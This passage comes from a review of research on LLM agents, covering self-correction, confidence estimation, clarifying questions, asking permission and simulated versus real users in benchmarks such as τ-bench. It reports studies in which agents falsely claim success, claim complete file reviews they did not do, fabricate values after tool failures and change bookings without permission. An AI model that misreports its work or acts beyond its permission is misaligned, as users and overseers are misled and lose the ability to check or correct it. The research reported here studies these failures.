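Huang and colleagues had two other objections to work on self-correction. First, reviewing takes extra model calls, and a simple majority vote can make better use of them. On the maths problems, a vote over nine answers scored 88.2%, while a debate among copies of the model that also used nine answers scored 83.0%. Second, some studies gave fuller instructions in the review than in the original request. In a sentence-writing task, putting those instructions in the original request raised the initial score to 81.8%, and self-correction then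 lowered it to 75.1%.

Agents often do get outside feedback, such as when a program crashes or a game displays "Nothing happens", and using it is a real skill. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' claim, which covers only correction without such feedback. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the dispute in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and concluded that self-correction works when the feedback is reliable, and that large-scale training can also make it possible.

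*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) makes a more direct challenge, arguing that models can correct themselves without outside help. Huang and colleagues' own results leave some room for disagreement about how harmful reviewing is. With one of their prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's score on the maths problems fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a loss of one question in 200, and stayed there after a second round.

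Reflexion's gains on HotpotQA are evidence that an agent can use feedback that it has failed, but not that the agent knew when it was wrong. ALFWorld is a less clear case. A rule about repeated actions needs no answer key and could work in a real kitchen, but the agent would not be told there when the task was complete. All of these results come from 2023 models, and developers have since trained models much more heavily to check their reasoning.

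### Can agents predict their own success?

Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) from single answers to whole tasks. Their P(IS), the probability "that I succeed", is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task given the information available at the time. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent changes the code of a real software project. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the agent started, at three points during the work and after it finished, so strictly speaking the experiment tests how well a model judges another copy of itself.

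These are the average estimates:

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate was far too high. Seeing the finished work didn't help the models tell good work from bad. AUROC was 0.51 to 0.58 after the work, slightly lower than the 0.53 to 0.64 before it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer, though the drop could be due to chance, since there were only 100 tasks.

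Telling the models to look for bugs made them more cautious. In one task, a model doing an ordinary review gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being right. A model told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would leave out the new information and gave the change a 25% chance, and the change did fail. But the instruction lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence about equally for good and bad work. A simple formula fitted to past results cut that model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the instruction cut it only to 0.30. Like agent B, a model corrected with such a formula can be almost perfectly calibrated and still be poor at identifying its failures.

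The estimates made during the work test whether a model can detect that something is going wrong. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three quarters was done. But it fell slightly more on tasks the agent completed than on those it failed, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure.

These models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and asking a model to state its confidence as a number may not be the best way to find out how well it can judge its own work. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) predicted success from the internal activity of small Qwen and DeepSeek models as they worked on programming and database tasks, and did so more accurately than methods based on the models' output. A model may therefore carry information about its chances of success that its stated confidence doesn't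 reflect.

Training can bring out some of an agent's ability to judge its own work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter ALFWorld agent when its stated confidence matched the outcome. The agent became better at predicting early which games it would lose, with no drop in its success rate. But given two attempts at the same game, it was no better at telling which would fail, so it had learned to recognise hard games rather than failing attempts. The same experiment on WebShop was inconclusive because the agent completed too few purchases.

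### False claims of completion

An agent can also report success when it has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way, but the database has no record of one. Advani looked for such cases in 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a test that checks the final state of the company's database.

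The agents failed in 1,730 of these conversations. In 36% of the failures, the agent claimed success in its closing message. In 44%, it admitted a problem or handed the customer over to someone else, and in the rest the message was unclear. Advani sorted the messages by key phrases such as "successfully", and a person who checked 200 of them agreed with 91.5% of the labels. False claims of success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

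False claims made up almost half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telephone-company tasks, where the customer could also check the result. The customer's ability to check may explain the lower share, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

Advani found a higher rate, 76% of failures, in AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps. Some agents in AppWorld record "success" or "fail" when they stop, and the figure excludes agents that stopped without recording anything. It also comes from older models such as GPT-4o. Language-model judges were little help in either test because confident wording or a long list of actions misled them.

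In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They checked whether the agent read the files it was supposed to review. Their OverclaimBench has five review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The files all fit in the models' context, and a file counted as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

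In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. These incomplete reviews divided as follows:

- 53% claimed to be complete.
- 27% did not mention the gap.
- 20% admitted it.

The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents completed more reviews when told to share the work among subagents, but most of the incomplete ones were still misleading.

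Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, so a score based only on defects found would rank them last, even though their readers knew to look further.

These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mainly on Claude Opus. The results also don't show whether the agents misjudged their work or misreported it. One explanation the researchers offer is that training rewards reports that look complete, since a grader who reads only the report can't tell whether the work was finished.

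Some false reports have a simpler cause, a tool that fails without a clear error message. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines what agents do when a tool breaks and returns no usable value. They made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence on how to report a failure cut this rate by about a factor of ten, and agents that received a clear error message reported it honestly. A missing error message can't explain the file reviews, though, because the agents' own records showed which files they had opened.

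## Asking questions and taking the initiative

An agent that notices it lacks information can often get it by asking the person it works for, but none of the six benchmarks allows this.

### One booking, five kinds of interaction

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon at the advertised fare of 150 dollars, but doesn't give a date. By the time the agent reaches the checkout, the fare has risen to 210 dollars. Then the person decides to go to Porto instead. This booking can involve five kinds of interaction:

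- **Answering when addressed.** The person asks whether the fare includes a suitcase, and the agent replies.
- **Asking a clarifying question.** The agent asks for the date, a fact it needs.
- **Confirming before a consequential step.** The agent asks whether to pay 210 dollars. It has all the facts but lacks permission.
- **Accepting a change of mind.** The agent drops Lisbon, keeps the date and looks for flights to Porto.
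- **Offering unrequested help.** The agent mentions that the flight clashes with a dentist's appointment.

Clarifying, confirming and offering help are forms of proactive interaction, because the agent makes contact unprompted.

Whether the agent should ask or act depends on what it knows and what it has already done. If the person's calendar shows a meeting in Lisbon on Friday, the agent can work out the date without asking. If the person had set a limit of 250 dollars, the agent could pay 210 without asking permission, and mentioning the price increase would be unrequested help. If the person switches to Porto before the agent pays, the task changes, but after payment the switch may incur a cancellation fee, so the agent should confirm first.

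*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests agents on web tasks in which a simulated user adds to the request, revises it or retracts part of it while the agent is working. Replacing Lisbon with Porto, for example, would be a revision.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates questions about permission from questions about facts. When an agent stopped to ask something, the test always replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents went ahead after 97.5% of 120 simple requests for permission but after only a third of questions about timing, because the reply didn't answer questions such as "which day?"

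### When is a question worth asking?

A question is worth asking if the expected gain exceeds the cost of interrupting the person. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this rule from decision theory to language-model agents. Let b(θ) be the probability that the person means θ, and U(θ, a) the payoff of action *a* if they do. The agent then compares acting with asking:

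1. Acting now is worth V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ)U(θ, a), the expected payoff of the best action.
2. A question *q* gets the answer *y* with probability p(y), which changes the agent's beliefs to b_y. Acting after the answer is worth Σ p(y)V(b_y) on average.
3. The value of the question is VoI(q) = Σ p(y)V(b_y) − V(b).
4. The agent asks if VoI(q) is greater than *c*, the cost of the question.

Suppose the agent is 60% sure that "Friday" means this Friday rather than next Friday. The right booking has a value of 1 and the wrong one has a value of 0. Booking now has an expected value of 0.6, and booking after a clear answer has a value of 1, so the agent should ask if asking reduces that value by less than 0.4.

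Several things change this figure:

- **Stakes.** If the right booking is worth 10, the question is worth 4.
- **Unreliable answers.** If the person's answer is right 90% of the time, the question is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If it is right only 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the agent would do just as well on its first guess.
- **Easy corrections.** If the person can fix a wrong booking at a cost of *k*, acting now is worth 1 − 0.4k, so the question is worth only 0.4k. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this comparison into an agent, which may act first when the user can easily correct it.
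- **Overconfidence.** An agent that wrongly believes it is 95% sure will value the question at 0.05 and probably won't ask.

Dong and colleagues had models estimate these quantities in a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. They compared the rule with simpler strategies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or stopping at a fixed level of confidence. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, after subtracting the cost of its questions:

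| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best simpler strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The simpler strategies had an advantage because the researchers picked the best setting for each question penalty after seeing the results. Even so, the rule should have led the agent to stop asking questions when the penalty was high. At a penalty of 0.20, the agent would have done better to ask nothing, so the model presumably overestimated how much it would learn from the answers.

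They also made an ambiguous version of WebShop by removing details from the instructions. "Buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt", and the agent could ask about size, colour or brand. This partly fixes WebShop's weakness with vague requests, but the agent chose from prepared questions, so it didn't have to work out what to ask.

On the original six benchmarks, an agent that knows exactly when to ask earns no more than one that always guesses.

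### Adding questions to ALFWorld

*Asking Before Acting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) let an ALFWorld agent ask questions in ordinary language. It added questions to the agent's possible actions, as ReAct had added thoughts. A second language model answered the questions, using a description of where everything was, which the researchers had extracted from the simulator. The agent's prompt contained two example games that gave a reason before each question, such as not knowing where an object is.

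With GPT-3.5, the agent won 85% of the games in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 65% for ReAct. It also needed only 6.3 physical actions instead of 13.1. With Vicuna-7B, a much smaller model, asking raised the success rate by more than 40 percentage points.

In ALFWorld, the agent's questions mostly replaced searching. An agent that asks where the egg is can go straight to it, even if it is in the garbage can. But ALFWorld's instructions are complete, so the questions gather facts about the room rather than clarify what the person wants. There is also no penalty for asking, and the simulated helper knows where everything is, whereas a real person might not know or might get tired of being asked.

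Chen and colleagues addressed some of this with two harder versions of ALFWorld. Ambiguous ALFWorld leaves part of the task open, so the agent has to ask what the person means. Multiround ALFWorld assigns another task in the same room, which tests whether the agent remembers earlier answers or asks again. ReAct failed most of the games in both, and the agents that could ask did much better.

A separate test with a robot arm limited the number of questions. The agent had to match coloured blocks to bases without knowing which colour went where. It could ask about all but one of the pairs, so it had to infer the last one by elimination. With four bases, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials, compared with 5% for ReAct, which had to experiment.

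### Adding follow-up requests to Mind2Web

In *On the Multi-turn Instruction Following for Conversational Web Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from Mind2Web's designers, turned Mind2Web tasks into 720 conversations. They grouped related tasks on the same website, split long ones into shorter requests and shortened the wording as people do in conversation. After a request about a wrestling ticket, for example, the next might refer to a ticket just as "one". The dataset, MT-Mind2Web, has 3,525 requests, about five per conversation.

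A request counts as a success if the agent gets every step right. With the large version of Flan-T5, the best method succeeded on 26.6% of requests in the new-task set, 15.7% on new websites and 25.4% in new subdomains. These rates are higher than Flan-T5's on whole Mind2Web tasks, but a request needs only about three actions, compared with seven for a whole task.

The follow-ups were hard to interpret, at least for models of the time. When GPT-3.5 rewrote each one as a complete instruction before passing it on, success usually fell, in one case from 26.0% to 19.8%.

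MT-Mind2Web tests whether an agent can follow a conversation, but not whether it can take part. The agent can't ask what a word like "one" refers to, and the person's messages are fixed in advance, so they stay the same whatever the agent does.

### Preferences that the person hasn't mentioned

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a vague travel request, and the agent has to discover the details. GPT-4o plays the traveller. When the agent asks about something relevant, the traveller hints at a preference, for example by mentioning a packed schedule instead of asking for a direct flight. If the agent makes no progress for several turns, the traveller volunteers a hint.

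The agent then chooses a flight, hotel or other option for each part of the trip. The best one earns 1 point, other suitable ones earn 0.8 and the rest earn nothing. In the main test, the agent can pick only one:

| Model | Score | Preferences learned by asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 24% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.31 | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20 | 13% |

These scores are low. Each part of the trip has three or four suitable options and ten relevant but wrong ones, so choosing among them at random would score above 0.2. Only 28% of GPT-4o's messages to the traveller successfully probed a preference.

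When agents could submit several options and keep the best result, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although it learned only 15% of the preferences in total instead of 27%. An agent can score well in that version by covering many possibilities without understanding the traveller. All of these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. *UserRL* (2025) later included a similar travel task among eight environments for training agents to interact with users.

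*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder kind of initiative, which is asking for information that the current task doesn't need but a later one will. Suppose a user dislikes crowded events but has never said so. An assistant could ask about this while arranging an outing, then decline an invitation to a crowded party when the user is away.

The ATRBench benchmark has 20 simulated users with 284 hidden preferences. Each user first goes through a series of everyday tasks, during which the agent can ask questions. The full text of these sessions stays in the agent's context, so the agent doesn't need a separate memory system. The user then goes offline, and the agent faces new tasks that each depend on one hidden preference. A program checks the agent's first relevant decision.

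The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, under four conditions:

| Condition | Later tasks handled correctly |
|---|---|
| No guidance about asking | 15.0% to 23.7% |
| Told that it may ask about lasting preferences | 13.3% to 32.0% |
| Told to ask one such question per session | 18.2% to 32.1% |
| Given the relevant preference (the "oracle") | 82.5% to 96.7% |

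Without guidance, every model scored at least 62 points below its own oracle result. The models could usually act on a preference once they had it, but they rarely asked. Requiring a question in every session didn't help much. Seven models complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden preference.

The 62-point gap overstates what better questions could achieve, because the oracle receives exactly the right information, while a real agent has to guess what will matter. Each user has about 14 hidden preferences, and a sensible question about aisle seats counts as a miss if none of them concerns seating. For 28% of the preferences, none of the earlier tasks was designed to involve the relevant kind of action, so the agent had little reason to think of them.

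### Do newer agents ask when something is missing?

*LHAW* (2026) makes existing tasks underspecified and gives the agent a tool for asking the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) uses tasks from *LHAW* to measure how often models ask unprompted. Each model ran 100 sessions on underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 and Claude asked their first question almost halfway through the work, when a wrong assumption may already have wasted some of it.

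*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests some of the leading models of late 2026. On information-finding tasks, where users most often leave out a requirement, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%.

Most of the questions were also about the wrong things. Of 609 questions from all the models, 24% were about something the user had omitted, 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to the requirements. An agent can therefore ask too little about what a request leaves out and too much about what it already states.

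The simulated user may be partly to blame, since its answers contradicted the task 9% of the time. Attempts with a contradictory answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines how agents handle vague instructions for running computer systems, where a wrong guess can do damage. Its 69 groups of tasks vary how clear the instruction is, how clearly it identifies the target and how much harm a mistake could cause. The scoring distinguishes acting on the wrong target from doing more than the person asked, and it distinguishes asking a question from refusing the task. Unclear targets caused most of the wrong-target errors. Signs of greater potential harm had only a weak effect on the agents' behaviour, although under the value-of-information rule higher stakes should make an agent much more willing to ask.

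### Asking for permission

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that current agents typically worked from start to finish without confirming anything along the way, and left the user to inspect the result. With such an agent, the traveller would learn about the 210-dollar fare after paying it.

DelegationBench has 156 short scenarios, such as a request to clean up a downloads folder. The model sees a proposed action and chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Forty-eight pairs of scenarios are meant to differ in only one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently.

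Pochampally compared ten models with the majority judgement of three computer-science students. Individual models acted in 20% to 59% of the trials where the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the trials where the students would have acted. Reporting both errors prevents a model from scoring well by always asking. But the students often disagreed, so their judgement is only a rough guide to what users want.

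Agreement with the students' labels can also be misleading. A simple keyword rule matched them 69% of the time, more often than eight of the models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. It mostly reacted to risky-sounding words rather than to the change that mattered in each pair.

All ten models asked less often when they had to do the task themselves than when they only judged what to do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but when it had tools to act with, it ended only 4.2% of its attempts with a question. The cause is unclear because the two tests differ in several ways, including that the agent with tools had to come up with the action itself. Still, a model's judgements about when to ask are weak evidence of when it will ask during a task.

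Clear rules helped. When a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models tested made the right decision at least 97% of the time. A user may therefore get more reliable behaviour by writing "check with me if the price goes up" than by trusting the agent's judgement.

### Help that nobody requested

An agent deciding whether to offer help must weigh the harm of failing to help someone who needs it against the annoyance of an unneeded offer. If the first harm is *M* and the second is *F*, the agent should offer help when the probability of need is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). For example, if missing a flight clash is four times as bad as giving an unnecessary warning, the agent should warn the person when it thinks the probability of a clash is above 20%.

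*PRISM* (2026) elaborates on this idea. It estimates separately whether the person needs help and whether they would accept it. When they are unlikely to need help, it requires more confidence that they would accept it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey, treats staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as options in a single decision, and a tactful agent may need to choose silence most of the time.

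*KnowU-Bench* (2026) tests initiative on a simulated phone and reports that agents sometimes miss chances to help and sometimes act when no help is needed. In one case, a grandmother usually checked the Beijing weather at about 8:10 in the morning, but the agent did nothing. In another, the agent wrongly decided that the user wanted to shop and opened a shopping app without asking. The benchmark also counts it as a failure if the agent goes ahead after the user has declined.

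More reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent false alarms. In an example from *ProAgentBench* (2026), a model that answered directly correctly classified a person browsing the web as needing no help. When it reasoned step by step, it inferred that the person might be doing research and concluded that they needed help.

*HALO* (2026) uses human judgements to examine why people accept or reject help that an agent offers unprompted. It covers missing prerequisites, obstacles, risks and opportunities in ten everyday areas. People found reminders more acceptable when the agent had looked at the relevant content first.

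### What does a needless question cost?

The tests treat needless contact very differently:

| Test | Effect of a needless question or action |
|---|---|
| Asking Before Acting (Chen and colleagues) | Lengthens the episode but doesn't lower the success rate |
| MT-Mind2Web (Deng and colleagues) | None, because the agent can't ask |
| UserBench (Qian and colleagues) | Uses one of 20 turns; a separate analysis gives less credit for late answers |
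| ATRBench (Wu and colleagues) | No effect on the main score; reported separately |
| DelegationBench (Pochampally) | Counts as an error if most annotators would have acted |
| PM-Bench (Liu and Gabriel) | Lowers F1 if the agent carries out an errand that isn't due |

Qian and colleagues rarely saw agents ask too much, and they acknowledge that UserBench doesn't explicitly measure the balance. An agent trained only to discover more preferences could learn to ask people too many questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, however, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that when prompts encouraged clarification, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful.

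To solve this, they trained the model with two rewards. One measures how much more probable the correct answer becomes once the model has the user's reply, which favours informative questions. The other depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which discourages questions about clear requests.

Some newer tests penalize agents for each question they ask. In the shopping test from *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a question uses up some of the shopper's patience and a rejected purchase uses up twice as much. If the agent learns as much from a rejection as from an answer, it should offer a product when it is more than 50% sure that the product is right, and ask a question when it is less than 50% sure. At 60%, for example, an offer uses up on average 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 times as much patience as a question.

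*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits the number of interruptions and penalizes poor questions more heavily. A language model rates how easy each question is to deal with (*r*, up to 20) and how valuable it is (*v*, up to 10). The penalty for a question is 1 plus weighted amounts based on 1 − r/20 and 1 − v/10. A clear question about the travel date would receive a penalty of little more than 1, while a long message about something the person had already said could receive a considerably larger one. This is more realistic than a fixed penalty, although it relies on a language model to judge what people find tiresome.

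### Should a capable agent infer the answer instead?

People leave out details partly because they expect a competent helper to fill them in. A good assistant doesn't ask which city someone lives in when the address is on file. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise instructs the model not to ask for anything it can retrieve with its tools. In PersonaCUABench, agents asked many questions about things the user had already stated, which also supports the objection that agents should infer more and ask less.

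The value-of-information rule partly supports this view. If better inference raises an agent's confidence from 60% to 95%, the value of a question falls from 0.4 to 0.05. A more capable agent should therefore ask fewer questions, so a low rate of asking isn't a fault in itself.

The tests can't show how often an agent could infer a preference without asking, because their designers choose cases where inference fails. Wu and colleagues kept only preferences that would lead an agent to act differently from its default, so a reasonable guess tends to be wrong. Real users probably have many preferences that an agent could guess correctly. A fair test would include both kinds of preference and reward the agent for telling them apart.

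Even a very capable agent can't tell which Friday a person means if nothing in their messages, files or past behaviour indicates it. Correctly predicting that the traveller would pay 210 dollars doesn't by itself give the agent permission to spend the money. And someone who hasn't yet decided between Lisbon and Porto has no settled preference to infer, though a good question might help them choose.

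## Simulated users and real people in agent tests

An agent can ask a clarifying question, such as which Friday the user means, only if the test includes someone who can answer. To fill that role, researchers replay messages from a recorded conversation, have a language model play the user, or recruit people.

MT-Mind2Web replays recorded user replies, which stop fitting once the agent says something new. If the original agent asked "Which colour?" and the customer answered "The blue one," an agent that asks about the size instead still gets "The blue one." Replay can test whether an agent understands a given message, but not whether the agent's own questions help.

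A simulated user follows a script that the agent can't see and writes a new reply to whatever the agent says. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) paid 38 cents per shopping task for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated user. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) used newer models and paid about 15 cents for both.

Real people take longer than simulated users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, or nine to ten minutes per conversation.

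| Method | What it can measure | Cost | Can researchers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversation | Understanding of fixed messages | Little, once the recordings exist | Exactly |
| Simulated user | Whether the agent can complete a task through conversation | Cents per conversation | As often as they like, though the wording varies |
| Recruited people | The same, plus real effort and satisfaction | Minutes of paid time per conversation | Only roughly, because people differ and learn the task |

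### One customer in τ-bench

τ-bench has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. One of the shop tasks works like this:

1. **The hidden script.** GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The script also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.
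2. **The tools and policy.** The agent has 15 tools, for example to look up an order or return an item. It also has a written policy, under which a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. Mei therefore can't do both.
3. **The conversation.** The agent has to find out what she wants, notice the conflict and work out the savings. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchanges save $41.64, so she should choose the return.
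4. **The check.** A program compares the shop's final database with the one correct outcome, in which the returned bottle is the only change. It also searches the agent's messages for both amounts.

The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the database is correct, r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required information, and each is otherwise 0. The agent can take any route to the right result, but the script must allow only one result. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote ambiguous scripts.

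The check can still miss a serious mistake. An agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm breaks the policy but earns the full reward.

### Success in every trial

A company that serves thousands of customers needs an agent that works every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is:

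pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. With 8 successes in 10 trials, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and the trials are independent, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸ ≈ 17%. Its pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight trials, would be almost 100%. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 80%. So pass^8 distinguishes an unreliable agent from one with fixed gaps in its abilities.

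GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in a single trial. Its pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

Mistakes by the simulated user also lower pass^k. Barres and colleagues had annotators check 50 shop conversations, and in 6 of them the simulated user made an error that prevented the agent from completing the task. If such errors occurred at random in 12% of conversations, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of 0.88⁸ ≈ 36%. But the errors may cluster in a few confusing tasks, which would lower the score less.

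### When the user also acts

In τ²-bench, which Advani used to study false claims of success, some simulated users have to do part of the work. Its new telephone-company tasks give the simulated customer a simulated phone. If the phone has no mobile data because it is in airplane mode, the agent can't turn that mode off itself, so it has to ask the customer to check the phone and do so. A program then checks whether the connection works.

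Barres and colleagues also ran a version without a customer, in which the agent received a summary of the problem and controlled the phone directly. GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. Some of the drop may come from having to find out what was wrong without the summary.

Giving the simulated customer a phone also made the customer's behaviour more reliable. The customer made errors in 16% of these conversations, compared with 40% in the shop tests and 47% in the airline tests. The phone's state limited what the customer could report, so the model had less room to invent things.

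In 2025, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telephone-company tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49%. The highest score Artificial Analysis lists is now 99.1%, equivalent to failing one of the 114 tasks, so these tasks no longer distinguish between the best models.

A successor, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026. According to Barres, it corrects some of the earlier tasks and adds tests of knowledge retrieval and spoken conversation. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains, including banking. Sierra, which develops the τ benchmarks, said banking scores could still improve by about 63 points, which implies a best score of around 37%.

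In the voice version, the simulated caller can interrupt or make listening noises while the agent speaks. According to Sierra, the best score for a voice agent rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. The leading models of late 2026 may do better on both new tests.

### Measuring the collaboration

Checking that the database is correct doesn't measure how much work the customer had to do. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) measures both the result and the process. An agent and a person share a workspace, and either can act without waiting for a turn. Together they plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper or analyse data. In the simulated version, GPT-4o plays a person with information that the agent lacks. In the real version, 99 people took part in 150 sessions with a GPT-4o agent.

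The main measures are:

- **Delivery rate**, the share of sessions that produce a result within the step limit.
- **Task performance**, the quality of the delivered results, from 0 to 1.
- **Initiative entropy**, which measures how evenly the two sides steer the work. If the agent sends a share *p* of the messages that take the initiative, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). An even split gives 1, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.47.
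- **Satisfaction**, the person's rating of the collaboration from 1 to 5.

Shao and colleagues also counted how often people edited the workspace themselves instead of sending messages or waiting, which gives a rough idea of their effort. These are the results with real people:

| | Travel planning | Related work | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone | 86% | 66% | 74% |
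| Satisfaction | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| Initiative entropy | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Share of the person's actions that were direct edits or searches | 24% | 32% | 21% |

Most people preferred the joint version of the related-work section, but their satisfaction with the process was close to neutral. They often had firm views about how to organise the papers and had to give step-by-step instructions. People were most satisfied with data analysis, where the agent did most of the work, so they don't always want to split initiative evenly.

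The preference figures may make collaboration look better than it is. Participants compared a result they had helped shape with one an agent had produced from their first request alone. The joint result was based on more information, and people may also favour their own work.

### How much say should the person have?

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, varied the person's role across 397 tasks in retail, telecoms, airlines, coding, research and bargaining. They define five levels, from full automation to work led by a human, and tested three of them. In one airline task, a passenger wants the cheapest economy flights on the following day:

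- Working alone, the agent kept the original business-class cabin and changed the booking without permission.
- As an equal partner, it asked about the cabin and got approval before making the change.
- When the passenger took more of a lead, the result was also correct, but the conversation took 50% more turns.

The process scores cover whether the agent's questions were necessary, whether it used feedback and whether its requests for permission were justified. The human intervention rate measures the person's effort as the share of steps they took.

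Equal partnership raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 points across five models. The number of tasks GPT-4.1 completed rose from 4 to 20 of the 30 research tasks but fell from 5 to 3 of the 31 airline tasks. More human effort did not guarantee a better result. In bargaining with Claude Sonnet 4, the simulated people took 94% of the steps and no task succeeded.

The timing of information also mattered. In another experiment, the simulated person volunteered information at a fixed point in coding and research tasks. The agent then succeeded at 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership, but failed at 13 that had succeeded, because the information came too early or distracted it. The simulated person's personality also made a large difference in some domains. In bargaining, the success rate varied by 63 points across three personalities.

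GPT-4.1 simulated all the "people" in the main experiments. It also judged the results and was the agent that gained most from partnership. Wu and colleagues repeated part of the study with other simulators, but none of the runs included real users. They also designed many of the tasks so that the person had information the agent needed. The gains are good evidence that agents can obtain and use such information, but weaker evidence about what human judgement adds.

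### How simulated users differ from people

The strongest evidence comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer. The people covered all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher score than people did.

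The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. They tended to state their full name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained ("This is ridiculous"), while simulated users politely tried another approach.

Seshadri and colleagues found similar differences in a study of 18 shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The first four rows below come from Zhou and colleagues and compare people with GPT-4o as the user. The last two come from Seshadri and colleagues:

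| Measure | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 49.0% | 15.3% |
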